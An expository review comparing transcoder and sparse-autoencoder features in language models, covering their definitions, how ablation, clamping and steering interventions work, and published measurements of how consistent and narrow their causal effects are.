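# Do transcoder features have cleaner causal effects than sparse-autoencoder features?

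## What are transcoders, and what does it mean to intervene on one of their features?

A transcoder is a small neural network trained to imitate one component of a language model, usually a feed-forward block, with only a few of its many internal units active at a time. These units are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has almost the same architecture but is trained to rebuild a vector of the model's activity from that same vector. Researchers can intervene on a feature of either network by switching it off or turning it up, then see how the model's behavior changes.

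### The model underneath

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each position by itself. Write $r^\ell$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, $h^\ell$ for the stream after attention, and $m^\ell$ for the MLP's output. Then

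$$h^\ell = r^\ell + \mathrm{attention}^\ell, \qquad m^\ell = \mathrm{MLP}^\ell(h^\ell), \qquad r^{\ell+1} = h^\ell + m^\ell.$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set the model out in this way. Each part only ever adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have written. (In the Pythia models the two parts run side by side, so the MLP there reads $r^\ell$.)

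The individual coordinates of these vectors, and the individual neurons inside an MLP, are poor units for explanation because most of them respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from the usual explanation for this, which is that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space and fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. A sparse dictionary is meant to recover these directions. It has far more features than the vector has coordinates, and it is trained to describe each vector using only a few of them.

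### The dictionaries in one notation

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to that activity. Dictionaries differ mostly in which of the model's activations the encoder takes as input and which the decoder approximates.

| Dictionary | Reads | Must reproduce | Its features write to |
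|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE | the stream at one layer | the same vector | the stream at that layer |
| Transcoder | one MLP's input | that MLP's output | that MLP's output |
| Skip transcoder | one MLP's input | that MLP's output, with help from a direct path | that MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | the stream at the feature's own layer | the MLP outputs of all layers, jointly | the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones |
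| Crosscoder | the stream at many layers | the same vectors | the stream at all those layers |

Stack the encoder vectors as the rows of a matrix $E$ and the decoder directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, and let $b_e$ and $b_d$ be learned constants. The activation function $\sigma$ keeps most features at zero. ReLU zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes everything below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. A residual-stream SAE is then

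$$z = \sigma(E r + b_e), \qquad \hat r = D z + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert r - \hat r\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The squared term in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises reconstruction error, and the sum favours using few features with small activations. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match, without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues use this form with ReLU. Other SAEs penalise the number of active features directly, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the loss this way for the JumpReLU dictionaries of the Gemma Scope collection.

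Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Any intervention has to account for the unexplained variance, which is up to 35% of the total.

A transcoder changes the input and, above all, the target:

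$$z = \sigma(E h + b_e), \qquad \hat m = D z + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert m - \hat m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

A transcoder takes the MLP's input and is trained to produce the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this for circuit analysis, which traces how one feature activates another. If feature $i$ is in an earlier layer and feature $j$ is in a later one, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, because the dot product is fixed once training ends. They also used the weights alone to find which vocabulary items would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top items were name fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

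Comparisons between transcoders and SAEs don't all use the same kind of SAE. Some use an SAE that reconstructs an MLP's output $m$ from $m$ itself, so it writes to the same place as a transcoder and differs only in what it reads. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares transcoders with SAEs of this kind, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues used SAEs on MLP *inputs* in a blind test of whether people could interpret the features. A result from one of these comparisons may not carry over to the residual-stream SAEs that most steering work uses.

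Paulo and colleagues also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct affine path from input to output:

$$\hat m = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(E h + b_e) + S h + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert m - \hat m\rVert^2 .$$

TopK already fixes how many features are active, so the loss needs no sparsity term. The extra matrix $S$ is meant to compensate for a limit on rank. While the same 32 features stay active, changes in the input can move an ordinary transcoder's output in at most 32 independent directions. A real MLP has no such limit. The skip path carries the dense, roughly linear part of the MLP's work and leaves the features to represent the rest. On Pythia 160M, with 32 of 32,768 features active, swapping in a skip transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.73%, compared with 1.23% for an ordinary transcoder and 1.10% for an SAE. The drawback is that part of the component's behaviour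 now bypasses the features, so it can't be ablated one concept at a time. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by Deng, Jin and colleagues, later applied a similar idea to SAEs, adding a small linear bottleneck alongside the sparse dictionary on the hypothesis that activations contain a dense component poorly suited to sparse description.

The cross-layer transcoder gives each feature one encoder and many decoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it, in the present notation, by

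$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E^\ell h^\ell), \qquad \hat m^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{k \to \ell} z^k ,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert m^\ell - \hat m^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert\, z_i^\ell\big),$$

where $d_i^\ell$ strings together all the decoder directions of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a constant chosen before training. The reconstruction of layer 10's MLP output thus draws on features from layers 1 to 10. In many models a concept, once computed, gets written again and again by later layers, and ordinary transcoders would need a fresh feature in each of them. A CLT can cover the whole series with one. It pays in parameters, with about half as many decoder matrices per feature as the model has layers, and it complicates interventions, as will become clear below.

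CLTs descend from crosscoders, and the two are easy to confuse because both span layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define the basic crosscoder as one shared list of activations, computed from many layers at once and decoded back into those same layers:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E^\ell r^\ell + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat r^\ell = D^\ell z + b_d^\ell .$$

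A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reconstructs activations across several layers, rather than the output of any component. Lindsey and colleagues call the basic version "acausal" because what a feature writes to a layer depends partly on later layers, so an intervention on the feature has no obvious starting point. In the strictly causal variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads one layer and predicts MLP outputs from that layer onward. Ordinary crosscoder features also may not really span layers. *fmxcoders*, a paper on a factorised alternative, reports that their decoder weights spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average drive each feature's activation.

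### Two meanings of "output-defined"

Transcoder features are defined by their outputs in the sense that the training target is the output of a component. The loss doesn't measure what the rest of the model does with that output, so a feature that the next layer ignores counts as much as one that determines the next word if they take up equal squared length in $m$.

A dictionary can instead take the output of the whole model as its target. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, do this with residual-stream SAEs. They insert the reconstruction $\hat r$ into the model, run the remaining layers with the model's own weights frozen, and train the SAE on

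$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

where $y$ and $\hat y$ are the next-token distributions of the original and the modified model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. The loss contains no term for rebuilding $r$. Braun and colleagues worried that such an SAE might reach the right output by a route that the original model does not take, and they had reason to, since its errors at every later layer were much larger than those of an ordinary SAE. A second version therefore adds a penalty for departing from the original activations at the layers downstream.

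An end-to-end SAE reconstructs the same activations it takes as input, but it is trained on how the reconstruction affects the model's later computation. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, and it is trained only on that MLP's output. Anyone arguing that transcoder features "are about effects" therefore needs to specify which effects, because the training covers direct effects on the residual stream but not effects on behaviour.

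### Ablating, clamping and adding

Take a residual-stream SAE first. The experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, takes the stream $r$ at a token position, and encodes it to get $z$. One entry of $z$ then changes, giving $z'$, and the stream becomes

$$r' = r + D(z' - z).$$

The remaining layers run as usual on $r'$. Since only feature $i$ has changed, the edit adds $(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$, a multiple of the decoder direction $d_i$, and the three kinds of intervention differ only in the multiple. Ablation sets $z'_i = 0$ and subtracts $z_i d_i$. Clamping sets $z'_i$ to a chosen value $c$ and adds $(c - z_i)\,d_i$. Adding a decoder direction skips the encoder and adds $\alpha d_i$ for a chosen strength $\alpha$.

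The effects of these interventions depend differently on the text. Suppose a feature has activation 4 on one token and 0 on the next. Ablation subtracts $4d_i$ from the first and doesn't change the second. Clamping to 20 adds $16d_i$ to the first and $20d_i$ to the second. Adding with $\alpha = 16$ adds $16d_i$ to both. Ablation therefore tests a feature only where its encoder fires, so any mistake the encoder makes affects the test. One known mistake is absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" fails to fire on "lion" because a more specific feature fires instead. Ablating the general feature then has no effect on that token. (Paulo and colleagues found absorption about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy.) Clamping to a high value tests almost only the decoder direction, often far outside its normal range. The 2026 edition of *Scaling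 Monosemanticity* describes the best-known case, in which clamping a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation shifted the model's output to related themes.

For a transcoder the experimenter encodes the MLP's input $h$, lets the *original* MLP compute its output $m$, and edits that output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the rule as

$$\Delta = D(z' - z), \qquad m' = m + \Delta .$$

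The MLP's output is added directly to the residual stream, so the stream entering the next layer also changes by exactly $\Delta$. The arithmetic is the same as for the SAE. A skip path doesn't change this, because $Sh$ is the same before and after the edit and cancels out.

Ablation removes a different quantity in the two cases. For a residual-stream SAE, $z_i d_i$ estimates how much of a concept the stream holds at that depth, whichever layers put it there, while for a transcoder it is only the amount that one MLP has just written. If an earlier layer or an attention head wrote the same concept, that copy stays in the stream and later layers can still read it. Ablating a transcoder feature is in this sense a smaller operation, which could explain a smaller disturbance to the rest of the model. Paulo and colleagues could not apply standard benchmarks for unlearning and concept erasure to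 transcoders, since these assume that the features contain all the information at a given position of the stream.

This contrast disappears when the experimenter only adds $\alpha d_i$. The edit doesn't use the encoder or depend on the MLP's output, so comparing dictionaries means comparing two directions and the lengths of the vectors added along them.

CLT features need more care because they write to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding each decoder direction at its own layer as the model runs can count the feature twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output may help cause layer 3's output, so an edit at layer 2 may already produce some of the change that the edit at layer 3 then adds again. Their solution, constrained patching, computes the edited MLP outputs once, holds the MLPs in a chosen range of layers at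 those values, and lets later layers run normally. The experimenter must choose where the range ends, indirect effects on MLPs within the range are lost, and no single run gives the feature's entire effect. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed at their original values, so the measured effect excludes anything the feature does by changing attention.

In their experiments, they multiply a feature's activation by $M$, so the edit is $(M-1)\,z_i d_i$. Setting $M = 0$ ablates the feature, but they usually set $M = -1$, which subtracts the feature's contribution twice. For one weak group of features, they needed $M = -5$ to see an effect on the output. They suspect, and may well be right, that the features capture only part of the underlying mechanism, so removing a feature exactly does not remove the mechanism. Because of these negative multipliers, many published "inhibition"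 results are not ablations, and they are limited evidence of how much the model depended on the feature at its natural strength.

### The part that the dictionary misses

All the formulas above edit the original vector. This is equivalent to decoding the edited activations and adding back the reconstruction error, because $Dz' + b_d + \varepsilon = r + D(z' - z)$, where $\varepsilon = r - \hat r$ is the error. If the experimenter changes no feature, the model behaves exactly as before, so any change in behaviour comes from the edit.

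The alternative is to run the model on the edited reconstruction alone, $Dz' + b_d$, which also removes $\varepsilon$. Comparing the output with that of the untouched model then mixes the effect of editing the feature with the effect of losing everything the dictionary failed to capture. A fairer baseline is the model running on the unedited reconstruction $\hat r$, but this does not fully separate the two effects, because later layers are nonlinear and may respond differently to the same edit when $\varepsilon$ is missing.

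The reason to drop the error anyway is that an explanation in terms of features should work with the features alone, and $\varepsilon$ can contain much that matters. In one experiment on subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2 2B, the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found that removing the error terms from a circuit destroyed its performance, and that restoring a narrow group of later features recovered it completely. The errors had evidently been supplying something those features needed. An ablation that keeps the error may therefore leave part of the target concept in place, which would make the ablation look both weak and harmless.

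With transcoders the choice applies to whole models. Replacing every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction gives a replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, using their largest CLT, with 10 million features, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They had picked prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the trivial ones.) Errors compound because each layer's features read a stream that earlier reconstructions have already distorted. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, which adds each MLP's error back as a constant and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors. By construction, it matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only until something is changed. After an upstream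 intervention the true error would change, but the constant would not. How far the two models then diverge has to be measured, and this is one of the main tests of whether transcoders predict anything about the original.

Occasionally the errors account for far more of the activity than the features do. On a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found that almost everything active on the scrambled words was error. They could not trace the refusal back to its origin, and no intervention on features would have helped.

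### One concept, one effect?

Templeton and colleagues distinguish the claim that the relevant concept is present whenever a feature is active from the claim that changing the feature produces relevant behaviour. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which is evidence for the first claim, and then expect the second to follow.

Hanna and Ameisen found a case where intervening on features has a clear effect only in some contexts. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" is coming. Transcoder features for the planned noun were active before the article appeared. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing the article, but only where the right answer was "an". Multiplying them by five on sentences the models had got wrong greatly improved the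 choice where the answer was "an" and hardly at all where it was "a". The features represented the coming noun in both groups of sentences, and about as many were active in each. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that "a" is the default, so the plan matters only when it has to override the default. If so, the uneven effect comes from the model's own computation and would appear even with a perfect dictionary of features.

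A feature that fires on one concept can therefore have several effects, and this isn't necessarily a flaw in the feature. But a dictionary can add to the problem if a feature's decoder direction mixes several effects, or if its encoder misses many of the cases where the feature should fire. It is an open question whether training on what a component writes, instead of on what the residual stream contains, yields features whose effects are more predictable across contexts and have fewer side effects.

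## What makes a causal effect clean, and how clean are those of residual-stream autoencoders?

A feature's causal effect is clean if it is both predictable and narrow. It is predictable if intervening on the feature has the same effect from one context to the next, and that effect matches what the researcher forecast from the feature. It is narrow if the intervention changes little besides its target. An effect can be predictable without being narrow, as when turning up a feature makes a model mention bridges in every conversation but also ruins its arithmetic. It can also be narrow but unpredictable, as when a feature affects only politeness but makes the model more polite in some conversations and ruder in others.

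All the measurements below come from residual-stream SAEs. None of these studies intervened on a transcoder, so their results provide a baseline for comparison but don't show whether transcoder features have cleaner effects.

### Does the effect repeat?

Both of the main measures of predictability start from logits, the raw scores, one per vocabulary token, that the model converts into next-token probabilities. For a context $c$, $\Delta_c$ is the model's vector of logits with the intervention minus its vector without it. The direction of $\Delta_c$ shows which tokens' logits rose and which fell, and its length shows how large the overall change was. Repeating the intervention in $n$ contexts gives $n$ of these vectors, and both measures test whether they point the same way.

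Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, compares each context's logit change with the average change:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \cos(\Delta_c, \bar\Delta), \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \Delta_c .$$

This is the signed stability score. Duan also uses an absolute version, which drops the minus sign from negative cosines. A feature can therefore score well even if its effect reverses direction in some contexts, as long as it stays along the same line. This is a lenient measure, since the sign matters a great deal to anyone steering with the feature.

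Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the contexts with each other instead. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), rescales every effect to length 1, $v_c = \Delta_c / \lVert \Delta_c \rVert$, and averages the cosine over all pairs of different contexts:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} v_c \cdot v_{c'} .$$

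If the score is at least 0.80, they call the feature's effects a directed ray, meaning the feature has one consistent direction of effect.

For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, an intervention might have effects $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in three contexts, raising the first token in the first two and the second token in the third. The average effect is $(2/3, 1/3)$. Its cosine is 0.894 with each of the first two effects and 0.447 with the third, so the stability is $(0.894 + 0.894 + 0.447)/3 = 0.745$. The three pairs of effects have cosines 1, 0 and 0, which gives a ray score of 0.33. Three identical effects would score 1 on both measures.

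The gap between 0.745 and 0.33 arises mostly because stability and the ray score use different scales. When the effects in all $n$ contexts have the same length, $C_{\text{ray}} = (nS^2 - 1)/(n-1)$, which is close to $S^2$ for large $n$. The ray-score cut-off of 0.80 then corresponds to a demanding stability of about 0.89. If these effects are all at right angles to each other, the ray score is 0 but the stability is $1/\sqrt{n}$, because each effect is part of the average it is compared with. That stability is 0.58 for three contexts and 0.06 for 256, so a low stability score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of contexts.

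### What else moves?

Measuring narrowness requires a list of things that ought to stay still, and nobody has a complete one. Duan uses a second SAE, attached to a later layer, as a substitute. Let $\Delta u_{j,c}$ be the change in the activation of that SAE's feature $j$ in context $c$, and let $P$ be a fixed panel of features that are often active there (1,024 of them in the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B). The collateral count per unit of effect is

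$$\tilde C = \frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_c \#\{\, j \in P : |\Delta u_{j,c}| > 0.05 \,\}}{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_c \lVert \Delta_c \rVert},$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. The numerator is the average number of later features that move noticeably. Dividing by the average size of the logit change is meant to stop a feature from looking narrow merely because its effect is weak.

It only partly succeeds, because the threshold stays at 0.05 while the feature and logit changes grow with the strength of the intervention. Suppose an intervention moves ten later features by 0.04 each and changes the logits by a vector of length 1. No feature crosses the threshold, so the score is 0. If the changes scale in proportion, doubling the strength moves each feature by 0.08 and gives a logit change of length 2, so the score is $10/2 = 5$. Doubling it again lowers the score to $10/4 = 2.5$. The intervention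 is equally narrow in all three cases, so comparing two dictionaries on this score is safe only if the interventions are about equally strong.

Turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge ought to activate later features for San Francisco, but each of those also counts as collateral. Duan's score measures how broadly an effect spreads, and a broad spread isn't always harmful. Still, among features of similar strength, it seems reasonable to prefer the one that disturbs fewer others.

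### One consistent direction is rare

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One uses ReLU, one TopK, and one is a Matryoshka SAE, a TopK variant that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction once with the feature and once without it, so neither run included the reconstruction error.

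Hoang and colleagues expected the result to depend on what a feature does. They call a feature value-like if it carries a fixed piece of information, such as a connection with Paris, whatever the prompt is about. They call it pointer-like if it supports an operation whose output depends on the prompt, such as copying whichever word followed an earlier phrase.

The value-like features came from RAVEL, a test built on facts about cities. Given the prompt "The city of Paris is located in the country of", a search procedure looks for a small set of features whose values can be replaced with those from the matching Tokyo prompt to make the model answer "Japan", without changing its answers about Paris's other attributes. The pointer-like features came from four tasks: copying from strings of random words, matching trigger words to labels defined in the prompt, applying invented rules such as "Every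 storpist is a stopin", and translating single words. Translation is a mixed case, because the prompt sets the language but the answer comes from the model's training. A feature qualified as pointer-like if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and was consistently active across different prompts.

| Features tested | With enough data | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional pattern | Diffuse | No supported pattern |
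|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features (about 0.2%) have one consistent direction of effect. The share is 0.06% for the ReLU SAE, 1.2% for TopK and 0.3% for Matryoshka. (The table leaves out 26 value-like features whose effects lie on one axis with both signs or fall into a few separate clusters.) Among pointer-like features the share is 3 in 239, or 1.3%, although a feature that qualified in two tasks counts twice there. Value-like features therefore do no better than pointer-like ones on this strict test, but they do better on a looser one. Between 14% and 36% of them, depending on the SAE, have effects that stay within a few dimensions,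 compared with about 1% of pointer-like features.

The last column contains uncomfortably many features. For these features, FEGA found support for none of the patterns it tests, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their claims to them. Leaving them out changes little. The three pointer-like rays are then 3 of 80, and the value-like ones are 5 of 2,955, 14 of 726 and 6 of 991. The selection of features is a more serious concern. The RAVEL search picked 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, and a fifth of a language model's features are unlikely to have much to do with which country a city is in. Many probably play only an incidental role, and such features may have small and erratic effects. The results are therefore better evidence about features in general than about features for facts.

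The pointer-like features, by contrast, matter to the model. Removing nine TopK features lowered accuracy on the label-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. In all twelve combinations of task and SAE, removing the pointer-like features lowered accuracy more than the random removals did. So a task can depend heavily on a set of features even though almost none of them has a fixed direction of effect. This makes sense for copying, because the word to be copied changes with the prompt. Removing a copying feature should lower the model's score for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another.

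For such a feature a low ray score isn't a defect. A researcher who knew what it copies could forecast its effect in each prompt quite well, even though the effect changes from prompt to prompt. The planned nouns in Qwen-3 are a similar case, since they influenced the choice of "an" but hardly that of "a". If one dictionary contains more value-like features than another, its scores will look more orderly even if neither dictionary is better at isolating what the model does.

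The variation in all these results arises after the intervention. Ablating feature $i$ always removes a multiple of the same decoder direction $d_i$, but the later attention heads, MLPs and normalisation steps turn that removal into different logit changes. Transcoder features also have fixed decoder directions and write into the same stream, so the same later layers process their output. If their effects are more consistent, the reason must be the directions they learned, or where in the model and in which contexts they write them.

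### Can a researcher tell in advance?

Duan tested whether one can tell which features will steer cleanly before trying them, using 300 features in each of four models. Each test added the feature's decoder direction, at strength 1, to the last token of a 48-token Wikipedia passage. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were chosen at random, and in others the feature was weakly active or inactive. Unlike FEGA, this tests a feature well outside its natural contexts.

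Duan then fitted a regression that predicts the scores from statistics that require no intervention. Some describe the geometry of the dictionary, including how crowded a feature's decoder direction is (how close the nearest other decoder directions are). Others cover how many features tend to be active alongside it, the shape of its activations, and its direct logit footprint, which is its decoder direction multiplied by the model's output matrix, ignoring any later layers. The main version leaves out how strongly the feature activates, because otherwise the regression could simply reflect that strongly activating features have strong effects.

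The forecast columns below give the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores on features left out of the fitting, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. For the other two columns, Duan ranked unseen features by predicted cleanliness and steered with the best and worst groups (25 to 32 features each) on new passages. Those two columns use the absolute version of stability.

| Model, steered layer → layer where collateral is counted | Forecast of signed stability | Forecast of collateral count | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted clean / messy |
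|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 8 → 10 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 → 5 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 → 16 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 → 20 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

These forecasts are much better than chance or forecasts from a feature's firing frequency, which never reached 0.14 on either target in any of the models. But they are far too weak to rely on for a single feature. In Gemma, even the regression barely predicted absolute stability (0.03), and its score for signed stability fell to 0.24 once Duan removed the part that effect size and the feature's natural activation could explain. The corresponding scores were 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.49 in Pythia and 0.37 in Llama, so the regression's forecasts in those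 models reflected more than a proxy for strength.

The practical benefit is less consistent. Choosing features by forecast improved both stability and collateral only in GPT-2, and the collateral result there is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia it improved stability, though the chosen features also had larger effects. In Llama it cut collateral by about a quarter, with effects of equal size in the two groups, and this is the most convincing collateral result. Gemma's improvement was statistically significant but only 4%.

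No single statistic worked everywhere. Crowding was the best guide in GPT-2, where features with close neighbours disturbed more of the later features, as one would expect if pushing along $d_i$ also pushes partly along its neighbours, which later layers read. The best guide to collateral in Pythia and Llama was the direct logit footprint, and the best guide to stability in Gemma was the length of the encoder vector. When Duan switched the Llama experiment from dictionaries of 32,000 features to ones of 128,000 and kept everything else the same, the forecasts still clearly beat the baselines, but the main method of choosing features no longer produced a significant gain in either absolute stability or collateral. How clean a feature looks depends on the dictionary as well as the model, which is a reason for caution in attributing a difference between an SAE and a transcoder to the training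 target alone.

The levels of stability may be more informative than the forecasts. Stability is high in Pythia, middling in GPT-2 and low in the two larger models, which roughly tracks the number of layers left after the intervention. Pythia has one, GPT-2 has four, and Gemma and Llama have more than a dozen. Four models that also differ in size, training data and type of SAE can't establish the cause, but distance from the output probably has some effect. Dictionaries should therefore be compared using interventions at the same depth.

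Duan and Hoang's team both studied Gemma's residual stream at layer 12, but they used different SAEs, and one added features while the other removed them. Duan's signed stability for Gemma on the new passages was below 0.11 in every group. Effects at right angles to each other would give 0.06 if each average included all 256 passages. In both studies, then, a feature at this depth of Gemma had almost no shared direction of effect across contexts.

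A limitation of all of Duan's results is that the interventions were far gentler than practical steering. The average output KL was at most about 0.007 in the three smaller models, too little to change much of what a model writes. Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2, where the features predicted to be clean kept their stability advantage at strengths 0.5, 1 and 2 but lost their collateral advantage at 2. For the same clean features at strength 1, the collateral score was 1.71 in this sweep and 3.49 in the main experiment, so it is safer to rely on differences within an experiment than on absolute scores.

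### What activates a feature and what it promotes

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that the texts that activate a feature, which usually give it its name, are a poor guide to whether it is good for steering. The paper offers two scores to show why. Both start with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find which tokens the direction would favour if no later layers acted on it. Let $L$ be the 20 tokens it would favour most.

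The input score compares the list with what activates the feature. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature was most active in a large collection of text, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score compares the list with what happens when the feature is turned up. Arad and colleagues give the model a bland opening, "In my experience,", and add to the feature ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They then look at the best-ranked token from $L$, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

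$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\, p .$$

For a token near the top, $r/|V|$ is almost zero, so the score is close to the probability that the model now assigns to the best token on the list. The decoder direction suggests which words will become likelier, and the score tests this directly with a single run of the model.

Two features in Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. One in layer 8 activates on "primary", and its logit-lens list consists of forms of that word. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its logit-lens list consists of forms of "hair",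 and amplifying it by a suitable amount makes the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair is a mess. Someone choosing features by the texts that activate them would have picked the layer 8 feature over this one.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were mostly in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third, with low scores of both kinds in between. Few features scored high on both. Those that did tended to promote tokens that often accompany their top token instead of the top token itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

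To see whether the output score helps with steering, they counted how many tokens from the list appeared in each generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 without selection and 1.1 to 1.4 among features with an output score of at least 0.9, while keeping random subsets of the same size changed nothing. Preferring late layers explains only part of the improvement, since features from those layers alone averaged about 0.8 before selection and 1.1 to 1.4 after it. The test is partly circular because the output score measures whether turning up a feature makes the listed tokens more likely, and the success measure counts those same tokens, so some agreement is guaranteed. A better test needs a target that doesn't come from the decoder direction.

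### AxBench and the replies to it

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, provides such a target. Each test pairs a concept, described in words, with an ordinary instruction, and the method must make the model include the concept in its answer. A second language model gives the answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so the maximum is 2. SAEs did badly, and the result became a standard argument against steering with them.

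Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the benchmark on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, first with all features and then with only those above a given output score. The table also includes prompting and three other methods for comparison. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, ReFT-r1 learns a direction for each concept with weak supervision, and DiffMean subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

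| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, which is accurate relative to AxBench's own figures, but some of the improvement came before any selection. At layer 31, the rerun alone raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and selection added another 0.083. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or unstable ratings from a language model could explain the jump from the rerun. Compared with their own unfiltered run, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

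The filtered average also covers fewer concepts than the averages for prompting and LoRA, which include every concept in the benchmark. When a feature fails the filter, its concept is left out of the SAE average. The result shows that the good features of an SAE steer about as well as some supervised methods, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for the concept somebody needs.

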